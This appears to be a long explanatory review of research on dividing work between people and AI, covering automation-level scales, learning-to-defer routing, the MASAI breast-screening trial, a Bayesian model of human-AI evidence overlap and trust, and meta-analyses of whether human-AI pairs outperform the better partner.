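A function such as "screening" is too large to hand over as a single piece. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For the decision stage the three authors used a ten-point scale, which runs roughly as follows:

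| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it is programmed to in that case |
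| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

MASAI shows why one level of automation per system is not enough. A machine and a radiographer gather the images, and both the software and a radiologist analyse them. The software is at about level 4 in deciding whether to recall a woman, though the instruction to recall the riskiest 1% by default pushes it higher for that group. It is at about level 7 in deciding how many radiologists should read the images, since it allocates the examination and the reader then sees the score.

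Parasuraman and colleagues choose a level of automation by first asking how it would affect the person's mental workload and situation awareness (whether she knows what is happening and what is likely to come next), and whether she would grow complacent or lose skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. A typical result is to automate analysis heavily but leave risky decisions to a person.

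The scale ranks authority and leaves out much of what distinguishes the arrangements above. A radiologist is at level 4 whether she sees the software's suggestion before or after she looks at the images, but she makes an independent judgement only if she sees it afterwards.

### What happens to the work that remains

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject the assumption in both schemes that designers can divide up work and share it out between people and machines. (MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for the Fitts list.) They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a method that only assigns tasks will miss its main effects. They would rather ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

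A rough calculation for the MASAI trial shows how AI triage can change radiologists' work. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the examinations scoring 10 contained 87–90% of the cancers that screening detected. The trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support. If the same shares held, a radiologist working through the double-reading list would see a cancer in about one of every 18 examinations, and a colleague on the single-reading list in fewer than one of every 1,000. Without the software, both would have seen one in about every 160. By removing some second readings, the software has also created two different jobs, one of which is to look for cancers that are almost never there, with no second reader to catch a miss.

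Interdependence analysis, which Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed for teams of people and robots, is meant to help designers decide how team members should share a task. The designer breaks the task into subtasks and lists what each one requires, such as a kind of sensing, knowledge or skill. She then writes down several ways to staff the task, each with one performer and one or more possible supporters, and gives each team member a colour for each subtask. For a performer, green means able to do the subtask alone, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means able to contribute but not to finish, and red means unable. For a supporter, green means help that makes the work quicker, yellow means help that makes the result more reliable, orange means help that the performer can't do without, and red means no possible help.

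Suppose a robot has to fetch a coffee mug but doesn't always recognise one. The Fitts method would compare the robot with a person and assign recognition to the person. The analysis colours the robot yellow as performer and the person yellow as supporter, which marks a chance for the person to help when the robot is unsure. Johnson and Bradshaw call such optional help soft interdependence. Interdependence is hard when the help is required, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move a heavier load. In their experience, how a team handles soft interdependence often separates great teams from good ones.

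Each relationship the designer decides to support then becomes a requirement on the interface. The parties must be able to observe what matters about each other and, as Klein and colleagues also required, to predict and direct each other. In the mug example, the robot has to show that it is unsure, the person has to know roughly when it will ask, and the robot has to accept her answer. By 2001 the roboticist Terrence Fong had designed a robot that asked its operator questions, such as whether an obstacle was a rock. If the answer came too late, the robot decided for itself, so the operator could help without holding it up.

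Interdependence analysis corrects a fault in the lists by making designers consider how people and machines could help each other before fixing their roles. But it relies on the designers' judgement of who can do what, and its colour ratings aren't numerical. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of complementarity don't show whether an engineer should automate a given function. The method only partly answers this complaint, because it lays out the workable options without measuring which performs best.

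### Deciding case by case

Computer scientists approach the same problem with numbers. Their method, *learning to defer*, trains a model together with a rule that sends some cases to a human. The training aims to make this quantity as small as possible:

expected loss = E[(1 − r(x)) · loss of model + r(x) · loss of human]

Here *x* is a case, and *r(x)* is 1 if the rule sends it to the human and 0 if the model answers. The loss is the penalty for a wrong answer, which might be 1 for any error or much more for a missed cancer. *E* is the average over all cases. Each case therefore adds the loss of whoever handles it, and the best rule sends a case to the human whenever her expected loss on it is lower than the model's.

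Take an invented set of 100 cases, 60 of them routine and 40 unusual, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer. The table gives the number of right answers:

| Who answers | Routine (60) | Unusual (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 57 | 20 | 77 |
| Human alone | 51 | 32 | 83 |
| Routine to the AI, unusual to the human | 57 | 32 | 89 |
| The same, but a random quarter of the unusual cases go to the AI | 57 | 29 | 86 |

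A designer with a Fitts list would give this whole job to the human, because she is better overall. Routing gets six more cases right than she does alone, because the AI is better on one type of case. The expected loss falls from 0.17 to 0.11. In the last row, ten unusual cases reach the AI by mistake, and it gets five of them right on average, where the human would have got eight. If half of the unusual cases went to the AI by mistake, the score would drop to 83, the same as hers alone.

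Sending an unusual case to the AI instead of the human loses 0.3 of a right answer on average, while sending a routine case to the human instead of the AI loses 0.1. When the type of case is uncertain, it should therefore go to the human if the chance that it is unusual exceeds one in four.

Training the model and the rule together can also produce a model that is less accurate on its own. Suppose engineers could tune the AI to get 59 routine cases right instead of 57, but it would then get only 10 unusual ones right. Its total alone would fall from 77 to 69. With perfect routing, the pair's total would rise from 89 to 91, because the human would handle all the unusual cases.

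The analysis so far treats the human's performance as fixed. The example assumes that she gets 32 of the 40 unusual cases right whether they come mixed with routine ones or one after another. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) criticizes earlier work for this assumption, including a 2020 paper on learning to defer by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag. Its argument, which is close to Dekker and Woods's objection in economists' terms, is that people may change their beliefs and effort when they learn which cases reach them.

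### Fact-checking with a confident machine

Agarwal and colleagues designed an experiment to allow for that response. Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, and they could search the web. They earned a bonus of 35 cents for each correct answer, and a lottery rewarded accurate probabilities. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its output so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it scored at 70% were true.

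In July 2024 a first group of 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability that the statement was true. They got 73.5% right, and the AI alone would have got 73.3%, but which did better depended on the AI's probability. When a calibrated AI gives 81%, people who follow it are right 81% of the time, but the researchers estimated from the first group's answers that people shown this probability would be right only 79% of the time. At 24%, people would be right 73% of the time, compared with 76% for following the AI. At 57%, they would be right 64% of the time, compared with 57% for following the AI.

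These estimates give a rule for when to ask a person. If *V(x)* is people's accuracy when they see a score of *x*, then asking the person has accuracy *V(x)*, answering "true" has accuracy *x*, and answering "false" has accuracy 1 − *x*. The best achievable accuracy is the largest of the three. Asking the person is the most accurate option when the score is between about 33% and 69%, and outside that range the AI should answer by itself.

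In September 2024 a second group tested five policies, with eight statements under each for every participant:

| Policy | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9 |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3 |
| People decide everything and see one of three coarse scores | 72.5 |
| AI answers confident cases, people the rest without AI | 74.7 |
| AI answers confident cases, people the rest with its probability | 74.9 |

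The AI alone would again have scored 73.3%, so people with advice on every case did worse than the AI, and routing did better than either. Nearly all of that gain came from choosing whether the AI or a person answered, since showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added a statistically negligible 0.2 points. Routing also saved labour. People who saw advice on every statement spent about 45 seconds on each, while the average under the best policy was about 20 seconds, counting the automated statements as zero.

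Most of the shortfall on confident cases came from people's overconfidence in their own research. Of the statements that the first group rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting participants' undue distrust of the AI. Moehring said in an interview (Krass 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*) that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

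The researchers had predicted each policy's accuracy from the first group alone, and every prediction fell within 1.6 points of the result. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Dekker and Woods, that nobody can foresee how people will respond to a new division of work. People did spend about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely uncertain, but the effect on the quality of their own evidence was small. Sessions lasted under an hour, so the experiment can't show how people's skills or habits change after months of seeing only the uncertain cases.

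In an August 2026 revision, the authors projected the results onto GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, with web search. They kept people's response to each score as measured in 2024 and replaced only the AI's scores:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (%) | 73.3 | 86.4 |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability (%) | 74.1 | 83.0 |
| Best routing policy (%) | 75.7 | 86.7 |
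| Share of cases sent to people (%) | 45.5 | 13.9 |

People would still get about one case in seven, but they would add almost nothing, because most of those cases lie near the edge of the band where the person and the AI do equally well. Giving people the final say on everything would lose more than three points. Some of Sol's remaining errors are probably not errors, since the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 that were checked. Better labels would change the figures somewhat, and might leave people with even less to add.

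### Fewer readings, more cancers

MASAI tested its division of work on patients, with trained readers and over a much longer period. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the AI-supported procedure or standard reading by two radiologists. The radiologists had to know which procedure they were following, so they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

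*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. The latest publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), adds the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

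| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

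Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with practically the same rate of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly met the standard the investigators had set beforehand, which allowed at most 20% more interval cancers. The trial has shown that this reduction in reading does not make screening much worse on this measure, but not that it makes interval cancers rarer. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also calls the 12% reduction non-significant.

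AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, yet the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next round of screening would presumably have found some of the others, and some may never have caused harm. The panel thinks the extra detections are mostly a benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Overdiagnosis would also produce small tumours, so the grades are better evidence. Among the extra cancers still confined to the milk ducts, about half were high-grade and none of the increase was in the lowest grade.

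The trial compared whole procedures, so it can't separate the effect of routing from that of the marks or the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%. It also didn't measure the software alone, so it shows augmentation but can't show whether there was synergy. The readers were unusually well placed to work without a colleague. All 16 belonged to one unit, 14 had more than five years' experience of breast imaging, and the trial barred anyone with two years of experience or less from the single-reading list.

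## How much could a pair gain in principle?

How much a pair can gain depends on how much the partners' errors differ. If a radiologist and a program miss exactly the same cancers, combining their answers won't find any of them, but if they miss different cancers, each has evidence that could correct the other's misses.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large the gain can be. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags her, the chance that she has the disease is 6.5%, because healthy people are so numerous that most flags are false alarms. If both flag her, the chance is 83.1%, which may be enough to start treatment.

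That calculation assumes that the doctor and the AI used separate evidence. If both flagged her because of the same shadow on the same X-ray, the AI's flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. Most real cases lie between these extremes, and the same group of researchers has built a model to cover them. The February 2026 version covers numerical estimates, while the November version, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), covers yes-or-no decisions. The November version is used below unless stated otherwise.

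### Cues, capability and overlap

The model starts with a question whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Each party's evidence consists of *cues*. For a physics problem, a cue might be a relevant principle, a telling detail in one of the answer options or the memory of a similar problem. Each cue is a noisy reading that tends to be higher when the answer is yes. The noise in each cue is independent of the noise in the others.

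A cue's evidence can be written as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds it gives for yes against no. Positive log-odds favour yes. Log-odds from separate cues add up, so each party's evidence is a single sum. A party working alone answers yes if its sum is above zero.

A party's capability, τ, is the number of its cues multiplied by the information in each. Its accuracy alone is

accuracy = Φ(√(τ/2))

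where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. The formula follows from how the sum behaves. Over many questions, the sum lies on average a distance τ from zero on the correct side, with a standard deviation of √(2τ). The party makes a mistake when noise carries the sum across zero, which is √(τ/2) standard deviations from the average.

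The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. Suppose she has 20 cues worth 0.05 each. One such cue would make her right only 56.3% of the time, but all 20 give her a capability (τH) of 1 and an accuracy of 76.0%. She might work with any of these three AIs:

| AI partner | Its cues | Cues she also has | Overlap λ | Capability τA | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
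| Equal | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 76.0% |
| Weak and redundant | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 63.8% |
| Strong | 80 | 16 | 0.2 | 4 | 92.1% |

A more capable AI doesn't necessarily overlap less with the human. If an AI picks up cues at random from a fixed pool, and the human has a fifth of the pool, then on average she has a fifth of the AI's cues, however many it collects. Amin and colleagues therefore treat overlap mainly as a property of the field of work. Overlap would change if the AI gained access to a new kind of data, such as readings from a new sensor, or if people started attending to different things.

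### The best possible combination

The AI gives the human its total evidence, for instance as a probability. She multiplies her own sum and the AI's by a weight each, adds them, and answers yes if the result is positive. The difficulty is that both sums include the shared cues. She can't subtract them, because she sees only the AI's total, but she can choose weights that allow for them:

weight on her own evidence = (τH − λτA) / (τH − λ²τA)

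weight on the AI's evidence = τH(1 − λ) / (τH − λ²τA)

For a yes-or-no answer, only the ratio of the weights matters. The AI's weight divided by hers should equal the share of the AI's cues that she lacks divided by the share of her cues that the AI lacks. She and the equal partner each lack 80% of the other's cues, so she should weight both sums equally. She lacks 20% of the weak AI's cues, while it lacks 80% of hers, so its evidence should get a quarter of the weight of her own. With the strong AI the shares are reversed, so its evidence should get four times the weight of hers.

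Someone who does this is never less accurate than either partner alone, and is more accurate unless one partner's cues include all of the other's. With the equal partner she reaches 81.9%, almost six points above either of them alone. With the strong AI she reaches 92.3%, barely above the 92.1% it reaches by itself, because the AI lacks only 4 of her 20 cues. A large gain requires partners of similar ability who know mostly different things.

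She would do better still if she could see each of the AI's cues instead of only their total. She and the equal partner have 36 different cues between them, and weighing each one once would make her right 82.9% of the time. So an AI that shows its evidence could in principle add something that one that gives only a probability can't, although a real person would need the time and skill to go through it.

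### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect means treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it rests partly on what one already knows. If the doctor doesn't realize that the AI relied on the same shadow she did, she will believe her patient has an 83.1% chance of disease when the chance is 6.5%. In WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, compares this to an echo chamber. Kong and colleagues cite experiments in which people made this mistake when forming beliefs and making financial decisions.

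In the model, a person who completely neglects the overlap multiplies the AI's sum by β, her trust in the AI, and adds the result to her own sum. At β = 1 she takes the AI's probability at face value, and below 1 she shrinks it towards 50%. For example, at β = 0.285 she treats a probability of 99.5% as if it were 82%. A weak AI that reports its uncertainty accurately already gives probabilities near 50%, so its weakness alone is not a reason to shrink them.

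Her accuracy is Φ(r), where

r = (τH + βτA) / √(2(τH + β²τA + 2βλτA))

The top line is the average strength of the combined evidence, and the bottom line is its spread. The last term under the root is the price of double-counting: a shared cue that happens to mislead her does so twice. For the weak AI at β = 1, r is 1.25 / √3.3, or 0.688, which gives an accuracy of 75.4%. All three cases come out as follows:

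| AI partner | Human alone | AI alone | Ideal weights | Neglect, β = 1 | Neglect, β = 0.285 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 76.0% | 76.0% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| Weak and redundant | 76.0% | 63.8% | 76.2% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Strong | 76.0% | 92.1% | 92.3% | 91.6% | 87.2% |

With the equal partner, neglect does not reduce accuracy because the ideal weights happen to be equal. But it makes her overconfident, believing she has a 93% chance of being right when the chance is 90%. This matters when the output is an estimate or a probability. In the February model, which penalises the squared distance between an estimate and the truth, neglect can make even an equally capable AI harmful. If the human, the AI and the background knowledge are equally informative and 80% of the AI's evidence is shared, her average squared error rises from 0.50 alone to 0.51 with the AI.

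Amin and colleagues' general principle is that the benefit of an AI equals the value its new information would have to someone who used it perfectly, minus the loss from how the person actually uses it. If the loss is larger than that value, the person would do better without the AI.

For yes-or-no decisions, though, the loss from double-counting alone is small. The formula implies that a person with β = 1 never falls more than about 1.4 percentage points below the better partner, whatever the partners' capabilities and overlap. Misplaced trust can cause a much larger loss. In the table, a person who gives the strong AI too little weight falls almost five points below the AI alone.

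### Synergy, impairment and automation

Kong and colleagues distinguish three regimes by who is most accurate. In synergy, the human and AI together are most accurate. In impairment, the human alone is most accurate, and seeing the AI's advice makes her less so. In automation, the AI alone is most accurate, and involving the human lowers accuracy.

For a person who neglects overlap, impairment can occur only when λ is greater than 1 − β/2, which is 0.5 at full trust. Even then it occurs only when the AI's capability is below τH(β + 2λ − 2)/β. Above that threshold there is a band of synergy, and above the band comes automation. For a human who is right 76.0% of the time, synergy requires an AI whose accuracy alone falls in these ranges:

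| Trust | Overlap 0.2 | Overlap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | Up to 89.9% | 70.8% to 77.7% |
| β = 0.285 | Up to 81.6% | Up to 76.9% |

More overlap narrows the band from both ends. At full trust and 80% overlap, an AI has to be nearly as good as the human before it helps her at all, and once it is slightly better than her it should work alone. In this model, if there is any overlap and the person keeps neglecting it as the AI improves, the AI alone eventually outperforms the pair. This would never happen if the person used the ideal weights, so the case for removing the human here rests on how people use the AI, not on their having nothing to contribute.

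The table also shows why undertrust can protect people. At β = 0.285 and 80% overlap, the impairment range disappears. The weak AI in the example deserves a quarter of the weight that the human gives her own evidence. A person who doesn't notice the overlap but distrusts the AI, with β at 0.25, makes the same decisions as the ideal combiner because her two mistakes cancel out. With the strong AI, which deserves four times the weight of her own evidence, the same distrust makes her substantially less accurate than the ideal combiner. Training people to trust AI more could therefore help in one job and harm in another.

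According to the university's announcement of the work, carried by WebWire, a pair with a lot of overlap and neglect will do worse than either partner alone. Under the theorem, the pair does worse than the stronger partner but still better than the weaker one. The stronger partner is the human in the impairment regime and the AI in the automation regime.

### What the model leaves out

Kong and colleagues call their decision rule a substantial simplification. Real people don't add up weighted log-odds, and language models don't literally draw cues from a pool. The main results require only that the two sums follow normal distributions with the right correlation, but that is also an assumption. Kong and colleagues also assume that the AI reports a probability that reflects all of its evidence. A chatbot that confidently states a wrong answer violates this assumption.

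Two of the model's omissions matter more for how much a pair could gain. The model gives each party one capability for the whole job, so it leaves out jobs where the human is better at some kinds of case and the AI is better at others. The routing example in the previous section gained six cases in 100 from that difference, so a pair in the model's automation regime might still gain if someone could sort the cases. The model also fixes the human's own evidence, so it leaves out people who look less carefully because an AI is available, or who search harder because the AI disagrees with them.

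### Estimates from real conversations

Kong and colleagues tried to measure trust and overlap using a public dataset, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). That study took 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models, and had people answer them alone or by chatting with an AI. The AI was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. Chang and colleagues found that an AI's accuracy on its own did not predict the accuracy of people using it.

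The dataset covers 643 workers from a crowdsourcing site. Kong and colleagues kept only the cases in which a worker had first answered alone and stated her confidence, and the AI had then chosen one of the options. That left 2,199 cases from 315 workers. With the AI's help, the workers' accuracy rose 21 points, from 61.2% to 82.4%.

This is a large augmentation but not synergy. Workers with GPT-4o got 85.1% right, and GPT-4o alone got 88.4%. In the 1,160 cases with GPT-4o, workers ended up right 51 times when the model was wrong, and wrong 89 times when it was right. Workers with Llama got 79.5% right, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o was therefore in the automation regime, and Llama was on the border between automation and synergy. Workers responded to correct advice in much the same way whichever model gave it, and the same was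 true of incorrect advice, so nearly all of the difference in their gains came from the models' abilities.

The estimate of β was 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), so workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the ideal weight. Kong and colleagues interpret this as undertrust and simulated how much better-calibrated trust would improve accuracy. Where the worker and the AI disagreed, the simulated rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. It sided with GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers. This raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because the workers could read the model's answers and judge the reasoning.

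That low weight may partly reflect missing information rather than undertrust. The researchers measured the AI's evidence on a question by its accuracy over about 50 attempts at that question. In 62% of cases the AI had been right every time or wrong every time, and they counted a perfect record as 99.5%. The workers saw a single conversation and had no access to this record. At β = 0.285, a perfect record counts as about 82%, close to the two models' combined accuracy of 84%. A sensible person who knew roughly how good the AI was overall, but not how it did on this question, would behave in much the same way. Telling workers to trust the AI more would not give them the missing information.

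Overlap was even harder to measure. One method gave 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, with about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and none in moral reasoning. Another gave 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, which reverses their order. Kong and colleagues prefer the lower figures because the first method measures overlap directly from how human and AI accuracy vary together across questions. The data show that workers did not ignore overlap completely, but estimates of how much of it they noticed range from about a third to all of it. If overlap is as low as the preferred figures suggest, double-counting could hardly have affected the results, and ChatBench is a weak test of that part of the theory.

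The estimates are also for models that are now two years old. If workers' habits stayed the same, a stronger model would be further into the automation regime than GPT-4o was.

### Do people and machines make different mistakes?

A person and an AI with low overlap should make errors on different items, and this has been easier to measure for images than for exam questions. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) asked 145 people to label 4,800 distorted pictures as one of 16 things, such as a bear, a boat or an oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks labelled the same pictures. Some pictures were mislabelled by nearly all the people and hardly any of the networks, and for others it was the reverse.

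A statistical procedure then combined the answers of two parties at a time. Nobody saw anyone else's answer, so the results show how useful the combined information was, unaffected by people misusing advice. The procedure estimated how strongly two parties' confidence in each label was correlated, with 1 being perfect correlation. The correlation was about 0.7 for two people and for two networks, but only about 0.4 for a person and a network.

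Steyvers and colleagues used a different standard for success, under which a mixed pair had to do better than both two people and two networks. This comparison is useful for a screening programme that already pays two radiologists and is considering replacing one with software. Mixed pairs often met the standard, sometimes even when the network was less accurate than the person, because a second person would have repeated more of the first one's mistakes. However, they met it only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. The acceptable difference in accuracy was fairly small, and it would have been limited even with no correlation between them.

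On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs got 63.6% right when the procedure used only their labels, and 74.8% when it also used both parties' confidence ratings and corrected for the labels each tended to confuse.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with language models and a harder task. Neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2 saw a real research abstract and a copy with altered results, and had to choose the real one. The models did slightly better than the experts. Yet adding a human's judgement improved every combination of models, and a model gained more from a human partner than from another model. The advantage of adding a human was no longer reliable when the procedure for combining judgements ignored confidence.

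For that experiment, Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models that were not the best available at the time, because a vastly better partner might leave the human nothing to add. Their result is good evidence that a somewhat weaker human can still contribute, but it doesn't show how long that will remain true as models improve.

### No rule works everywhere

Steyvers, Yáñez and their colleagues used past cases with known answers to learn how much weight to give each party. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that something of this kind is necessary. They consider two or more parties who each give a calibrated probability that the answer is yes, meaning that when a party says 90%, the answer is yes 90% of the time. A fixed rule, such as averaging the probabilities or following whoever is most confident, turns these probabilities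 into a yes or a no.

The theorem concerns rules that are guaranteed to do at least as well as the *least* accurate party in every possible situation. This is a much weaker requirement than synergy, but only rules that essentially always follow the same party meet it.

This is surprising, since averaging two honest forecasts seems safe. A set of 64 cases built by the method in their proof shows how it can fail:

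| Cases | Partner A's probability of yes | Partner B's probability of yes | Average | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 100% | 95% | Yes |
| 27 | 100% | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | 70% | Yes |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | 65% | No |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | 65% | No |

Both partners are perfectly calibrated. For instance, partner A says 90% in 30 cases, and the answer is yes in 27 of them. Each partner alone gets 5 cases wrong, while averaging their probabilities or following the more confident partner gets 6 wrong. A's calibration fixes how often A is right across all the cases where A says 90%, but A could be right more or less often in those where B says 40%. In this example, A is never right in those cases. A rule that answered no to that combination would do well here and badly in some other set of cases.

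The theorem is compatible with the model of Amin, Kong and their colleagues, in which an ideal combiner never does worse than either party alone. That combiner knows both parties' capabilities and the overlap between them, and the model assumes normally distributed evidence. Peng and colleagues assume neither. Their theorem applies to yes-or-no answers scored by how many are right. If probabilities are scored by squared error instead, averaging them always does at least as well as the worse party.

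A pair that always follows the same partner can safely make one exception, when the other partner is completely certain and calibrated. One partner could therefore make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious errors. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because that figure may not hold in the cases where the partners disagree.

Otherwise, a guarantee requires knowing how the parties' judgements relate. Sometimes their errors are independent, as in the classic argument that a majority of jurors is more reliable than any one of them, but we can't assume this of a person and an AI. The pair can instead learn from a record of cases in which both gave a judgement and the right answer later became known. In the example above, they would quickly learn that 90% and 40% together mean no, and could then get all 64 cases right. A hospital could collect such a record by having radiologists write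 down their opinion before they see the software's. It would need to start again when the software changed, since the new version might make different mistakes.

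## Do human-AI pairs outperform the better partner?

In the experiments published so far, human-AI pairs do not outperform the better partner on average. Many of the gains in the previous section came from formulas that combined two separate answers. In most experiments and workplaces, a person instead sees the AI's output and decides how to use it, and may misjudge when to follow it.

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments of this kind published between January 2020 and June 2023. They accepted a paper only if it gave results for the humans alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many tested several versions of an AI or scored performance in several ways. The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers.

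Human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner working alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but they outperformed people without an AI (*g* = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). On a task where scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the pair would score about 2 points below the better partner and 6 points above the person alone.

The negative result is fairly robust. It stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when the researchers left out any single comparison, experiment or paper. Publication bias is unlikely to explain it, since journals would presumably prefer studies in which the combination succeeded. The augmentation estimate of 0.64 is less secure and may be somewhat too high, because small studies tended to report larger gains over the human alone, a common sign that disappointing results stay unpublished.

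Reviewers' definition of synergy pushes the result down a little, because they compare the pair with whichever partner had the higher average. If the human and the AI are equally good, chance will make one of them look better, and the pair has to beat the luckier one. This should matter little where one partner is well ahead.

### Who was better alone

About 98% of the variation in the synergy results came from real differences between the experiments rather than sampling noise, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair. Vaccaro and colleagues found that synergy depended most on which partner did better alone.

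| Experiments | *g* for synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

When the human was better than the AI, the pair on average beat both. When the AI was better, the pair still beat the human by 0.74 but fell well short of the AI. The overall average therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose. If the two groups were simply pooled, the overall average of −0.23 would imply roughly seven comparisons with a stronger AI for every three with a stronger human. As AI improves, the pair should do worse than the better partner in a larger share of comparisons.

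In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone on hotel reviews but better than either partner alone on birds. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same for both tasks, but people working alone got 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

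A second possible explanation for the result on the reviews is that the participants had almost nothing to add. A review is either genuine or fake, so their 55% accuracy was barely better than chance. Under the formula from the previous section, a person with that accuracy and an AI with 73% could reach only 73.4% together, even if they shared no evidence and the person weighted the AI's advice perfectly. Misjudging when to trust the AI lowered the participants' accuracy by four points, but perfect judgement would have brought them roughly level with it.

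The average result also differed significantly between two types of task. About 85% of the comparisons came from decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options. Only 34 came from creation tasks, in which people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The average gain on creation tasks could itself be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which an AI can do while the person supplies the idea.

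In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and the human then made the final choice. Only 3 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps. Explanations and statements of the AI's confidence, which had received much more attention, made no detectable difference on average.

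### The same test with generative AI

Most of those experiments used classifiers and other predictive systems. The team's review, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI. AI agents run it on a schedule, and the figures here come from the run of 26 October 2026.

The researchers started with 1,759 records from two databases and 12 earlier reviews. Whenever a paper qualified, an agent added the papers it cited and the papers that cited it as new candidates, which produced 15,495 records. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then looked for the full papers, kept 420, and extracted the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes.

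The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each step. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 checked a separate random sample of 30 at each step, because a model from another family might make different mistakes. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

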